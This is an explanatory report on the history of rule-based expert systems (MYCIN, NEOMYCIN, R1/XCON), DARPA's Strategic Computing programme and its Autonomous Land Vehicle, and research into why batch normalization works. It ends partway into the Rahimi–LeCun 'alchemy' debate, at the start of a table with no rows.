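William Clancey joined the MYCIN project in January 1975, and that April he wrote an essay about a single rule that stopped the program from prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to young children. Clancey (1993) recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* that he knew what all the words meant but couldn't see why the rule was correct. He later built GUIDON, a program for teaching medical students from MYCIN's rules. GUIDON showed that, contrary to the team's assumption, rules good enough for diagnosis weren't good enough for teaching.

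The published version of MYCIN's tetracycline rule prohibits giving the drug to children under eight. Tetracycline builds up in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, which people don't want. MYCIN contained the age limit and the prohibition but none of the reasons for them.

A doctor who knows the reason for a rule also knows when to break it. Tetracycline stains young children's teeth, which is an acceptable harm if a seven-year-old might otherwise die of an infection. If the drug were forbidden because it stopped children's hearts, the doctor should probably obey the rule even in an emergency. The rule would have the same wording in both cases, so neither a student nor a program could tell from it what to do.

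Clancey's other example is an outbreak of a form of meningitis in the San Francisco Bay Area. People normally caught the disease by visiting the San Joaquin Valley, but these patients hadn't been there. Freak winds had carried the organisms to them. The disease still spread in the same way, so a doctor who understood how it spread could explain the cases, but a program that only linked the disease to its usual circumstances could not.

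Critics call this weakness brittleness. A brittle system performs well on the cases its builders had in mind but fails badly just outside them, often without any sign of trouble. John McCarthy, a founder of AI, once told MYCIN that a sample of amniotic fluid, which surrounds a baby in the womb, had come from a male patient, and the program accepted it. Clancey argued his two medical examples from the contents of the rules, so they don't show how often brittleness would have caused a wrong prescription.

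MYCIN's rules also left its strategy implicit. One rule treats alcoholism as evidence for certain bacteria, but first requires the patient to be over 17. MYCIN's developers assumed that children aren't alcoholics, so checking age first avoids a pointless question. MYCIN couldn't distinguish this condition from a medical one. Other conditions were ordered so that the program moved from infection in general to meningitis, then to bacterial meningitis, then to particular bacteria, which was a sensible plan that the program couldn't state.

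The order of MYCIN's questions sometimes reflected no plan. The program tried the rules for a given goal in numerical order, which depended on when the rules were entered. In one consultation it asked about brain surgery, then crowded housing, then drinking. A student trying to work out why an expert would ask those questions in that order would have found no reason.

### What NEOMYCIN made explicit

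By the autumn of 1979, Clancey and his colleagues were designing a successor, NEOMYCIN. They kept the links between evidence and disease but moved the strategy out of the individual rules and into a separate set of general instructions that mentioned no particular disease. NEOMYCIN also had explicit family trees of diseases and patient conditions, with labels such as "unusual causes".

One instruction was to pursue unusual causes after common ones. When the program was considering bacterial meningitis, it found the bacteria labelled unusual and investigated each group. It would ask whether the patient's defences were weakened before asking about a particular blood count, much as a doctor starts with a broad question. The same instruction would work for another disease if someone supplied the family tree. To separate this out, Clancey's team spent many hours with the people who had written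 the original rules, who had never recorded why they put the conditions in that order.

NEOMYCIN still didn't reason from the causes of disease, so it explained the program's behaviour better than it explained the diseases. Clancey compared it with several other expert systems and found that none used the science that justified its rules. He also wrote a small program that related each of MYCIN's 40 rules for diagnosing bacterial meningitis to a step in an infection, such as how the organism enters the body or reaches the brain. But that program only explained the rules and played no part in diagnosis.

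Part of this gap exists because the rule writers could hardly have recorded mechanisms that their experts didn't know. When Clancey asked doctors to justify rules they followed, they very often couldn't, or answered slowly and tentatively. Clancey adds in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that most of MYCIN's causal rules described medical complications that nobody could easily express as physiological processes.

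There is also a good case that rules were the better tool for routine work. A doctor usually can't observe the route a bacterium took through the body and infers it after making the diagnosis, so a program that had to trace the route first would get stuck. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, report that programs working from first principles were usually too slow for large practical problems, and that people used them only for research. Clancey later noticed that a program also needs more information if it must check the reason for a rule before applying it, and may fail to use the rule in a case where it would have helped.

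### R1 goes to work

Digital let buyers of its VAX-11/780 computer choose from about 420 components, so most of the machines it sold were one of a kind. Orders often lacked necessary parts or included parts that wouldn't work together. Employees called technical editors checked each order and drew up assembly instructions, which held up production. Several attempts to automate the job with ordinary software had failed.

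John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University began work on R1 in December 1978. R1 completed each order and drew diagrams showing where the roughly 90 components should go. In *The Formative Years* (1981), McDermott says he showed Digital a prototype with about 250 rules in April 1979. He then gave R1 harder orders and asked Digital's experts to point out mistakes in the results. He wrote a rule to correct each mistake, plus several more for related situations that the expert had thought of in the process. By September R1 had about 750 rules, so it needed twice as many for special situations as for the basic task.

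These additions were more than patches, since the expert had to describe the general situation in which R1 went wrong. But R1 had to make the mistake first. That autumn six experts checked its work on 50 orders and found 12 errors, all easy to fix and nearly all at a finer level of detail than human editors worked at. Digital began using R1 in January 1980 and expected it to get at least 90% of orders right soon. From May to December, Digital's staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders.

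The reports divided about evenly among five causes. Only two, wrong rules and missing rules, were faults in R1's reasoning. The others were errors in the component database, mistakes in the input and misunderstandings by whoever filed the report. On those figures, wrong or missing rules affected about 16% of orders. McDermott concluded that R1 was still "a very inexperienced configurer" that had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders, so the 50-order test was weak evidence of how it would handle the rest.

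R1 improved with use. Polit, in *R1 And Beyond* (1984), calls it an integral part of Digital's manufacturing, and by then it was configuring every VAX-11 the company built in the United States. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon*, a course page, reports that by 1986 the system had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98% accuracy and estimates put the savings at $25 million a year. That figure may or may not account for maintenance costs, which Polit thought were probably the largest expense of an expert system. By Digital's measure, XCON was still a success, and the company kept extending it.

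Correcting mistakes one at a time suited this job because mistakes did little harm and were easy to notice. A supervisor checked R1's diagrams before anyone assembled the machine, and an impossible arrangement of parts would have shown up at assembly anyway. The same approach is riskier in medicine, where a doctor treating an unusual infection may not get a second attempt.

### How one new rule can disturb others

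R1 worked forwards from the order. It kept a list of facts about the order and the partly built configuration, and compared every rule with that list at each step. If several rules fitted, it generally chose the one that matched the most facts, on the assumption that this rule had been written specifically for that situation. Applying the rule changed the list, and the comparison began again.

This made it easy to add an exception, since a rule with extra conditions would take priority over the general one, but it also made side effects easy to miss. Suppose R1 has a general rule for putting a circuit board in the nearest free slot, and a maintainer adds a more specific one that puts a new disk controller there and also reserves the next slot. A terminal board that used to go in that next slot now has to go in another cabinet, where its cable doesn't reach. The new rule works as intended,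 and nobody has changed the rule for terminal boards.

Rules could also depend on facts that other rules recorded. One of R1's rules for terminal boards had eight conditions. Among other things, it applied only if the program had already recorded how many slots the board needed, how heavily loaded the connection was, and where the relevant frame sat in its box. If someone changed another rule so that it no longer recorded one of these facts, the terminal rule would stop applying.

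McDermott rewrote R1 with three colleagues in the first half of 1980 and was surprised by how much they could remove. A new version of the programming language made some rules unnecessary, and the team cut about 150 more by merging duplicates, finding more general rules and simplifying the method. He concluded that adding knowledge piece by piece was unavoidable, because experts could say what was missing only when they saw a mistake. He also concluded that this tended to leave a "convoluted" set of rules, and he expected R1 to need rewriting more than once.

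| Date | Approximate number of rules |
|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 |
| September 1979 | 750 |
| June 1980, after the rewrite | 500 |
| December 1980 | 850 |
| 1984 | 2,500 |
| 1987 | 6,200 |

McDermott also gives evidence that not every addition caused trouble. In late 1980 his team and Digital's engineers extended R1 to handle incomplete orders in a second pass and to follow a customer's special requirements. Nobody had planned for either ability, yet both needed "virtually no change to the rules already there". But R1 then had fewer than 1,000 rules. The number of possible pairs of rules grows with the square of the number of rules, from about 280,000 for 750 rules to 19 million for 6,200. Most pairs concern separate parts of the job and never interact, but a maintainer has to know which ones do.

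### RIME and the pace of new products

*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) describes XCON as still performing satisfactorily but getting harder to change. About half of its 6,200 rules changed every year, or about 60 a week. Digital had responded by developing a new rule language, RIME, and was rewriting XCON in it.

RIME is short for "R1's Implicit Made Explicit", and its aim resembled NEOMYCIN's. Its designers wanted programmers to state how the work was divided and the order of its steps, which in R1 had often been left implicit in the conditions of individual rules. Digital also grouped rules into modules, so that each maintainer could specialise in some products instead of having to know them all.

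The 1987 study assessed RIME's potential while Digital was still writing the new version. Researchers could compare how the two languages expressed the same knowledge and judge which would be easier to work with, but they couldn't know whether the RIME version would stay orderly after several years of new products and new staff, which had made the original hard to maintain. A stronger test would have given comparable maintainers the same product changes to make in both versions, then counted their hours and errors.

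No language could have prevented most of the yearly changes, because Digital kept changing its computers. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) describes the same problem with AT&T's telephone equipment. AT&T's program, PROSE, used organised descriptions of products instead of if-then rules, but for some products its knowledge changed almost as fast as XCON's. A deeper theory wouldn't have helped with all of these changes either, because some of AT&T's restrictions on which parts could go together were marketing decisions that nobody could derive from how the equipment worked.

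The choice of representation still affected how hard the changes were to make. PROSE automatically rejected contradictory descriptions, often before anyone ran the program, and Wright and colleagues say that this made it much easier to maintain. They were describing their own system and had no matched comparison with XCON. Digital had to change 50% of XCON's rules a year because of new products, but the experience with PROSE suggests that XCON's tangled structure was at least part of why each change was hard.

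### Deadlines and sponsors in the builders' accounts

The builders of MYCIN and XCON both mention pressure for quick results, but there is little direct evidence that it made them choose rules over deeper explanations. MYCIN's history even suggests the opposite. *Major Lessons from This Work* reports that government agencies interested in medicine wanted finished programs to send to hospitals and military bases. The agencies seemed to think that copying textbook sentences into rules could produce clinical expertise. MYCIN's builders thought the methods needed more research, and they couldn't find an agency that would pay for both the medicine and the AI.

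The MYCIN team applied for funding for the two halves of the work separately, and after three years of support from the National Institutes of Health, only the AI half won funding. The National Science Foundation, the Office of Naval Research and DARPA paid for the work that led to GUIDON and NEOMYCIN. Clancey's contract with the Navy's office for personnel and training research was worth $396,325. The team largely stopped extending MYCIN's medical knowledge, partly because the doctors on the team were moving on, and never tried the program on hospital wards. The sponsors who paid for research got an explanation of what MYCIN's rules lacked, but no finished product was delivered to the sponsors who wanted one.

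In the same chapter, the builders describe a habit that did not depend on pressure from a sponsor. They were "always tempted to add more parameters and rules" before reconsidering their whole approach, and they expected this to make them slow to discover the approach's basic limitations. A new rule brought a visible improvement the same day, while rethinking the framework might have taken months with no visible result.

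At Digital the commercial pressure is easier to document. The manager responsible for configuration wouldn't pay for R1 until he had seen a prototype, and after the demonstration the size of the problem created "a certain amount of pressure" to move on quickly. McDermott guessed that he could produce an adequate version in four or five months. His guess "somehow became a commitment" to have a program by the end of September 1979 that got at least 75% of orders right, and he met the deadline with a day and a half to spare. The deadline probably encouraged him to add rules quickly and tidy them up later. But the tidying did happen within months, and he could have translated the rules into the new language in a few weeks if only speed had mattered. Digital later paid for RIME too. Even a company interested only in selling computers has a reason to want a program its staff can understand if it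 will depend on that program for years.

Polit, who worked at Digital, gives the plainest account of how incentives affected the projects that followed XCON. Digital funded a new group of expert system builders for two years, after which the group had to get its money from other departments. Polit writes that this "favored short-term projects with quick results" over work that could have supported many applications. He had a stake in the criticism because he helped set up the central organisation that replaced this arrangement, but he describes a specific funding rule and its effect on which projects the group chose.

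By 1984 some researchers thought commercial money was changing the whole field. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records a panel at the main American AI conference of 1984. Drew McDermott of Yale introduced the panel, and R1's John McDermott also spoke. Roger Schank, a Yale researcher who had founded companies himself, complained that fewer people were working on hard problems and more on applications. He said someone from DARPA had told him the agency had more research money than researchers to fund, because industry was paying them to be developers.

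B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University blamed the science more. He said the field had "very weak theories of knowledge and even weaker theories of how to use them", and that people wrongly believed running 30,000 rules would make up for it. The two complaints are compatible, since a field with weak theories is likely to lose people to companies that want products. Ronald Ohlander, who represented DARPA on the panel, was less worried. A new industry had appeared with no engineers of its own, so scientists were filling in for them, and he thought there was room for both.

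Drew McDermott's worst case was an "AI Winter", in which disappointed sponsors withdrew their money and researchers hurriedly renamed their projects. In his scenario, this began with the collapse of DARPA's Strategic Computing programme, whose goals were a general expert system and a self-driving vehicle. John McDermott doubted that disappointment would have that effect. In his experience, the people who paid for expert systems were more cautious than the builders, and he expected them to keep paying as long as a reasonable share of the systems proved useful.

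## Strategic Computing and the Autonomous Land Vehicle

Strategic Computing began in 1983, a year before Drew McDermott imagined its collapse. DARPA spent just over $1 billion on the programme before it ended in 1993. Its most public project was the Autonomous Land Vehicle, a robot truck that had to drive itself along a test road near Denver on dates fixed in advance. DARPA cancelled the project even though the truck did well in its tests.

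The fullest account is Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002). DARPA commissioned their history, stopped paying for it before they had finished, and never gave them full access to its records. They got more and better documents from the garages, attics and basements of former staff.

### Why sponsors wanted visible uses

In the 1960s DARPA gave a few university laboratories money for AI with few conditions. This became harder after Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment in 1969, during the Vietnam War. According to the National Research Council, the amendment limited the Defense Department to basic research of "direct and apparent" use to specific military functions. Roland and Shiman go further and describe it as a ban on basic research. Congress repealed the amendment a year later, but the department kept the policies it had adopted to comply. By then Lawrence Roberts's computing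 office was demanding more interim reports. Roberts recalled that he had to add development work to make the research defensible, and that the office stressed possible impact over theory in its submissions to Congress on AI.

Britain's research council asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill to survey AI, and his 1973 report was harsh, especially about robotics. He suggested that the field's successes had come from modelling in older disciplines and owed little to AI itself. The Defense Department responded by setting up its own panel, which included leading AI researchers and raised some of the same questions. DARPA then moved money out of robotics and into research tied to military missions. This part of the pressure for results came from doubts about the science, since Lighthill's complaint was that the field had achieved little.

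George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975 to 1977, asked what the milestones and "mid-term exams" would be for every proposal. At the start of the 1970s, the computing office spent about 60% of its money on basic research and 40% on applied work. Under Heilmeier, the proportions roughly reversed. He had some reason to be impatient, since by his account a delegation of AI researchers told him that his job was to get money to good people and not ask questions.

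### A plan that Congress would buy

Robert Kahn took over the computing office in 1979 and wanted to rebuild its basic research. He thought that chips, parallel computers and AI were ready for large advances, and his case grew stronger in 1981, when Japan announced a programme to build intelligent computers. But he didn't want to say what the research would produce or when. He argued that asking him to do so was like asking the explorers Lewis and Clark to describe, before they set out, what they would find.

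Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, believed that Congress wouldn't fund Kahn's version of the plan. While Kahn was in hospital in September 1983, Cooper had a new recruit, Lynn Conway, rewrite it around military uses. Kahn agreed to supply the timelines on condition that the document named no author. The Good Science Project, a group that studies how science is funded, agrees that politicians would not have funded Kahn's version, and credits the promised applications with winning DARPA a larger computing budget.

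DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) sets out the resulting plan in layers. The bottom layer was shared facilities, such as networks and research computers. The next layers were microchips, then computers with many processors working in parallel, then "intelligent" functions such as vision, speech and expert systems. The top layer was three applications, one for each service: an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots, a battle-management system for the Navy and a reconnaissance vehicle for the Army. Cooper expected the applications to "pull" the lower layers along by creating demand for better vision and faster machines.

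DARPA planned a vehicle that could cross 50 km of open country at up to 60 km/h, choosing its own route. The state of the art was a university robot that rolled down a corridor and needed 15 minutes of computing for every metre. A vehicle at 60 km/h covers a metre in 0.06 seconds, so the same software would have had to run 15,000 times faster, even if open country were as easy to interpret as a corridor. DARPA hoped to get this speed from new parallel computers that did not exist yet.

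DARPA launched the applications and the research behind them together, so most of the vision software was not ready when work on the vehicle began. The aerospace company Martin Marietta won the $10.6 million contract for the vehicle in August 1984. Most of the vision researchers got their contracts between January and August 1985, and three groups got theirs in 1986. Clinton Kelly, who ran the vehicle programme, had asked experienced vision researchers what schedule would be reasonable and then "sort of added twenty percent" to their figures. After they objected, he settled on dates that they still considered too hard, though he thought them too easy.

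### "The Tyranny of the Demonstration"

According to Roland and Shiman, the road tests were originally due to begin in November 1985, but late in 1984 DARPA added one for May 1985, perhaps to coincide with budget hearings in Congress.

Martin had to build the truck quickly, so it bought most of the parts off the shelf. A video camera filmed the road ahead, and a program from the University of Maryland found the road's edges and calculated a line of points down the middle. A second program compared these points with earlier ones and chose a path, and a third steered. If the vision program failed or its output looked wrong, the second program could substitute a road based on stored data. The rules for the first test allowed the truck to rely on this substitute instead of vision for up to a quarter of the time.

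| Test | What the truck had to do | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| May 1985 | Follow about 1 km of fairly straight paved road | 1,016 m in 1,060 seconds, or 3.5 km/h, with 870 m under visual control |
| November 1985 | Reach 10 km/h on a straight, take a sharp curve at 3 km/h, stop at a T-junction, turn round and drive back, with no blind driving | Passed, with some erratic behaviour |
| November 1987 | Reach 20 km/h, average 10 km/h and avoid obstacles | Reached 20 km/h, averaged 14 km/h and steered round plastic bins at up to 8 km/h |

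Another demonstration, in June 1986, went so well that Kelly repeated it for the press a few weeks later. In the two months before it, Martin's staff had made more than 400 test runs, 60 of them over the whole track.

Following a road was much harder than Martin or Kelly had expected, and a run that worked one day could fail the next. The vision program could usually tell tarmac from the dirt beside it, but not once heavy vehicles had tracked dirt onto the road. Shadows, repair patches and the low autumn sun glittering on pebbles in the surface also caused errors.

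Maryland's first road-following program had worked in the laboratory, but outdoors it sometimes calculated that the road folded back underneath itself. The replacement assumed the ground was flat, which made it fast but inaccurate, and it failed on slopes. Another version could handle slopes but not curves. Maryland then solved the problem with curves, but the new program ran too slowly on the truck's computers, and Martin put it off until the second phase of the project.

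An observer from BDM, a firm that provided support for the programme, worried that the demonstrations were encouraging Martin to cut corners, and gave the flat-ground program as an example. The program was a shortcut, but it doesn't quite fit the definition of a patch, because the engineers knew why it worked and where it would fail. They just had no method that would work on every road.

The deadlines did more damage by changing what the engineers worked on. After the first test, Martin's engineers decided that they had wasted too much time on "things not appropriate to proof of concept", and from then on they worked increasingly on whatever the next milestone required. One subcontractor's program for avoiding obstacles was so specialised that it worked only on roads, so the company couldn't test it in a car park. In December 1985 DARPA added a yearly preview of the technology that Martin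 was preparing, which left even less time between deadlines.

### The vision researchers build their own vehicle

DARPA had also wanted the truck to be a test bed where university researchers could try new vision software. In April 1985 Martin announced a "national test bed" with a scientific steering committee, but preparing for demonstrations left its staff and the truck little time for risky experiments. The universities' programs wouldn't run on Martin's computers without a lot of extra work, and Martin had no connection to the ARPANET, the network the researchers used. The emphasis on speed also pushed aside questions that are easier to study slowly, such as how best to divide an image into regions. Chuck Thorpe of Carnegie Mellon University feared that the programme's scientific goals would be "subverted in favor of engineering and demos".

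Ronald Ohlander, DARPA's manager for AI, had expected something like this and had already paid Carnegie Mellon to test its software on a small vehicle of its own. In 1985 he backed the university's proposal for a larger one, Navlab, a converted Chevrolet van with computers and graduate students on board. It was running by early 1986, and its team had no public demonstrations to prepare for. In early tests it moved at 10 centimetres per second, while Martin's truck had already had to go nearly 30 times as fast.

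Some of the research did eventually reach Martin. During 1986 Carnegie Mellon supplied programs for planning paths and detecting obstacles, and in 1987 the truck received one of the university's parallel computers. That summer a team from Hughes, another contractor, brought its own planning software to Denver. The truck drove across open country on a route it had planned itself, avoiding gullies, bushes and rocks, which no autonomous vehicle had done before. This was arguably the project's best result, and it came from an experiment outside the formal demonstrations.

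The day after the November 1987 demonstration, a panel of DARPA officials and researchers met in Denver to review the project. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon praised Martin's efforts but called the programme "too much demo-driven". He said the company spent much of its time "shopping" for existing techniques to put together for a show. Kanade's university had a competing vehicle, so he wasn't a neutral judge, but DARPA took the panel's advice, dropped the milestones and told Martin to run the truck purely as a test bed.

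Few researchers came to work with the vehicle even when the demonstrations no longer kept them away, which suggests that the demonstrations had not been the only reason. Many were more interested in collecting images from the truck's sensors to study in their own labs, and Carnegie Mellon had its own vehicle, Navlab. The test bed alone would have cost $3 million to $4 million a year. The Army, which DARPA had expected to use the vehicle, showed little interest, and one officer complained that it was huge, slow and painted white. DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988.

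### Were the goals premature?

Navlab allows a rough version of the comparison proposed at the start of this report, between a group facing short deadlines and one with more freedom. Thorpe's team deliberately chose bad light and rough ground, which Martin's deadlines did not allow, but it didn't find a general method either. In 1991 the Carnegie Mellon researchers were still saying that no single vision system could cope with every kind of road, and that each had to suit particular conditions. They had also given up trying to use other laboratories' software, because it was hard to combine with their own and usually failed outside the laboratory. This is good evidence for the difficulty explanation.

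Strategic Computing's speech researchers also had targets with set dates, and by Roland and Shiman's account they met or exceeded the goals of the 1983 plan, as did the natural-language researchers. The vision researchers did not meet theirs. Since all three groups worked for the same agency under the same plan, deadlines alone can't explain the difference.

The design of a demonstration can also affect whether engineers take shortcuts. In March 1988 Lockheed showed the Air Force a version of the pilot's assistant in a flight simulator. The Good Science Project reports that the computing for a 30-minute flight took 180 minutes, and that nobody considered this behind schedule because the planners expected faster computers to make up the difference. Lockheed could therefore show what its software did without simplifying it to run at full speed. Martin's tests set minimum speeds, which gave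 its engineers a reason to prefer a fast program that assumed flat ground to a slow one that didn't. Despite its more forgiving test, the pilot's assistant never reached operational aircraft either.

During 1986, a new deficit-reduction law and other budget cuts reduced the computing office's share of Strategic Computing from $123.5 million to $83.4 million, despite successful road tests. The cuts delayed the parallel computers that the vehicle's designers were counting on, and Carnegie Mellon got one Navlab instead of the five it had proposed.

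Federal spending on basic AI research rose from $44 million in 1984 to $86 million in 1988, according to the National Research Council, so the programme did not simply take money from basic research. Applied AI spending, including Strategic Computing, rose faster, from $62 million to $188 million. The council warns that such budget labels are somewhat arbitrary.

The programme had several lasting benefits. It expanded a service that let university researchers have their chip designs manufactured, and it helped bring parallel computers into practical use, although they remained hard to program. The Navy got two working expert systems for planning. Carnegie Mellon had built five Navlabs by 1995. The second, based on an Army vehicle, used neural networks, which Strategic Computing had largely passed over, and reached 62 miles per hour (100 km/h) on the highway. That success gives some support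 to the effectiveness explanation, but for neural networks rather than Martin's method. The case that Martin's shortcuts were better engineering is weak, since they tended to fail as soon as conditions changed.

Roland and Shiman conclude that the vehicle stifled the research Cooper had expected it to advance. They also doubt that any plan could have coordinated inventions nobody had yet made. Both judgements seem right. The records best support incentives as the reason Martin's engineers worked on narrow fixes. DARPA set the dates, the engineers changed their priorities to meet them, and people inside the programme objected at the time. The difficulty of the problem better explains why the truck never came close to crossing open country at 60 km/h. Fewer demonstrations would probably have produced more knowledge about computer vision, but not the vehicle DARPA had described to Congress.

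## Batch normalization and the dispute over alchemy in deep learning

By 2015 neural networks with many layers were the standard way to recognise images by computer. Training them was slow, and a badly chosen setting could make it fail. *Batch Normalization*, by two Google researchers (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015), described a short calculation that engineers could insert between the layers to make training much faster. It also offered an explanation of why this worked. Other researchers repeated that explanation for three years, until a group at MIT published strong evidence against it.

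### How batch normalization works

Each layer of a neural network combines its inputs using adjustable numbers called weights and passes the results to the next layer. During training, the network processes a small batch of examples at a time. The training program calculates the loss, a measure of the network's error on the batch, and the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Larger steps speed up training, but steps that are too large can ruin it.

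Batch normalization rescales the values x₁ to xₘ that one unit of the network produces for the m examples in a batch:

μ = (1/m) Σ xᵢ

σ² = (1/m) Σ (xᵢ − μ)²

x̂ᵢ = (xᵢ − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

yᵢ = γx̂ᵢ + β

The first two lines calculate the mean and the variance, and the third gives the values a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. The network learns γ and β along with its weights.

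Suppose a unit produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 for a batch of four images. The mean is 5. The squared distances from it are 9, 1, 1 and 9, so the variance is 5. Subtracting 5 from each value and dividing by √5, about 2.24, gives −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If the network has learned γ = 2 and β = 1, the final outputs are −1.68, 0.11, 1.89 and 3.68. It could also learn γ = √5 and β = 5, which would restore the original numbers, so normalizing doesn't limit what the network can represent.

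If the weights feeding this unit doubled, it would produce 4, 8, 12 and 16, but the normalized values would stay the same. Training therefore depends less on the size of the weights. After training, the network uses a fixed mean and variance, so its output for one image doesn't depend on the other images in the batch.

With batch normalization, Ioffe and Szegedy matched the accuracy of a leading image classifier in 14 times fewer training steps. According to *BatchNorm ten years on* (2025), a viewer's notes on a talk Ioffe gave that year, Google needed about a month to train its Inception network on ordinary processors. Batch normalization halved that time, and the larger steps it allowed then cut it to three days.

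### Internal covariate shift

Ioffe and Szegedy attributed the improvement to a reduction in "internal covariate shift", which they defined as the change in the distribution of a network's internal values as its weights change. A late layer takes its inputs from earlier layers, so each time those layers update, it has to adjust to inputs it hasn't seen before. Some units also respond along an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat for large inputs. If the inputs drift onto the flat part, the gradient almost vanishes and learning slows. Keeping the mean and variance steady should prevent both problems.

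Batch normalization was more than the simplest kind of patch because it came with an explanation of the problem it fixed. If that explanation was right, batch normalization should make the inputs to each layer more stable, and making them unstable again should remove the benefit.

In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested whether batch normalization helps training by keeping the distribution of each layer's inputs stable. They trained three versions of a common image classifier on a standard set of small pictures: one without batch normalization, one with it, and one with random noise added after each batch-normalization layer. The average and spread of the noise changed at every training step, so the later layers kept receiving inputs with a new distribution. If stable inputs were the reason batch normalization helps, the third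 network should have trained badly. It trained almost as well as the second and much better than the first, although its internal values were less stable than those of either.

The network without batch normalization could not train at all with the same noise. A defender of the 2015 explanation could reply that unstable inputs are harmful, but that the next batch-normalization layer corrects them before they do much damage.

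The group's other experiment is harder to dispute in this way because it involved no noise. It measured how much updates to earlier layers change the gradient for a later one. If G is the gradient for one layer's weights at the start of a training step, and G′ is the gradient for the same weights after all the earlier layers have been updated, the shift is the distance between them, ‖G − G′‖. Networks with batch normalization had as much shift as ordinary ones, or more. In a 25-layer network that used only linear calculations, the ordinary version had almost no shift, while the version with batch normalization learned far better even though its G and G′ were nearly unrelated.

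This is only one way to measure a loosely defined idea. Anyone who proposed another would have to show that it predicts how fast networks train, which nobody had done for the old measure.

### A smoother path for training

Santurkar and colleagues proposed that batch normalization helps by making the loss change more smoothly as the weights change. Without it, the gradient can change abruptly, so a long step in a promising direction may increase the loss. They measured how much the gradient changed along each step and found that, early in training, the gradient was nearly a hundred times more predictable with batch normalization.

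They also proved a result about a single layer. Let g be the gradient with respect to the batch of values in the ordinary network, and ĝ the same gradient after adding batch normalization. Then

‖ĝ‖² ≤ (γ²/σ²) · (‖g‖² − (1/m)(Σgᵢ)² − (1/m)(Σgᵢx̂ᵢ)²)

If the loss responds only to the first value in the same batch of 2, 4, 6 and 8, then g is (1, 0, 0, 0). With γ = 1, the bracket is 1 − 0.25 − 0.45 = 0.30. The first subtraction removes the part of the gradient that would move all four values together, and the second removes the part that would spread them out. Normalization cancels both kinds of change, so they can't affect the loss. Dividing by the variance of 5 leaves 0.06, compared with the original 1, so the slope is much gentler. The size of the reduction depends on the numbers, and *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) gives a similar theorem with the caution that the reduction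 is considerable only in certain situations, such as when γ is smaller than σ.

Santurkar and colleagues tested the smoothness account with other ways of rescaling the values that did not keep their distribution stable. These also smoothed the loss, and the networks trained about as well as with batch normalization, which supported the account. The group concluded that batch normalization's success might have been "somewhat serendipitous".

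Theorists have offered other explanations, several of which could be true at once. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) emphasises that the method separates the length of a set of weights from its direction, so that training can adjust each independently. Others have credited batch normalization with adjusting the step size automatically or with making the starting weights matter less.

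Santurkar and colleagues' 2018 theory included an incorrect lemma, which stated that batch normalization puts the best weights closer to wherever training starts. Dannemann and Junike (2025), in *Batch normalization does not improve initialization*, disproved it with a network of one unit and three data points. They started the ordinary network at its best weights, (1, 3). By the lemma, these should also have been the best weights with batch normalization, but the gradient there wasn't zero. The counterexample shows that the lemma isn't always true, which is less than the article's title claims, and it doesn't affect the noise experiment or the smoothness theorems. Dannemann and Junike still describe the way batch normalization works as "not yet fully understood".

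### Networks without normalization

Most recent work concerns layer normalization, a relative of batch normalization that averages over the values for a single word or image patch instead of over a batch. It is common in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. In *Transformers without Normalization*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) plotted these layers' outputs against their inputs, and in the deeper layers the points formed an S-shaped curve. About 99% of values lay on the curve's nearly straight middle section, and the layers squashed the few extreme ones.

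They guessed that the squashing was what mattered, and replaced each normalization layer with γ · tanh(αx) + β, where tanh is a standard S-shaped function and the network learns α. With α = 0.5, tanh turns an input of 1 into 0.46 and an input of 50 into almost exactly 1. The formula needs no means or variances. Language models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters did about as well with it as with normalization, although the group had to tune the starting value of α for them. When the group removed tanh from image models and kept α, training collapsed. Two other squashing functions worked nearly as well as tanh, which fits the guess.

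This doesn't settle why batch normalization works, because the same formula didn't work well as a replacement in the older image networks where batch normalization is most common. But engineers had already trained some of those networks without normalization by combining several other techniques, so batch normalization isn't essential there either.

Theory followed this invention in the same month, when *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) derived a related function that treats extreme values more like normalization does. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) instead searched through many candidate functions and found one that outperformed both tanh and normalization.

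Researchers have also trained networks with normalization and removed it later. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2024 method by Heimersheim that gradually removes the layers from a trained network, with further training after each removal. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) describes removing all 25 normalization layers from a model the size of GPT-2 to make its behaviour easier to check mathematically. After some further training, the loss was only 0.0087 higher. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) finds that the last normalization layer has a special role, because without it the usual training objective keeps pushing the network's output scores higher. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports, however, that modern language models all still use layer normalization, in a simplified form that skips subtracting the mean.

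### Rahimi's complaint and LeCun's reply

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi of Google and Ben Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, received an award at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, for a paper from ten years earlier. Rahimi said in the acceptance speech that machine learning had become alchemy. Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* reports that he gave the alchemists credit for metallurgy, glass-making and medicines. But they also believed they could turn base metals into gold, and scientists eventually had to discard their theories. Rahimi wanted "simple experiments, simple theorems" that would show what each part of a system did.

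Yann LeCun, who then directed AI research at Facebook, called the comparison to alchemy insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argues that engineers have almost always built things before anyone had a theory of them, and that criticising machine learning for this is like criticising James Watt for not being Carnot. His five examples are accurate, but several leave out some relevant theory or measurement that came first.

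| LeCun's example | Theory that came later | What came earlier |
|---|---|---|
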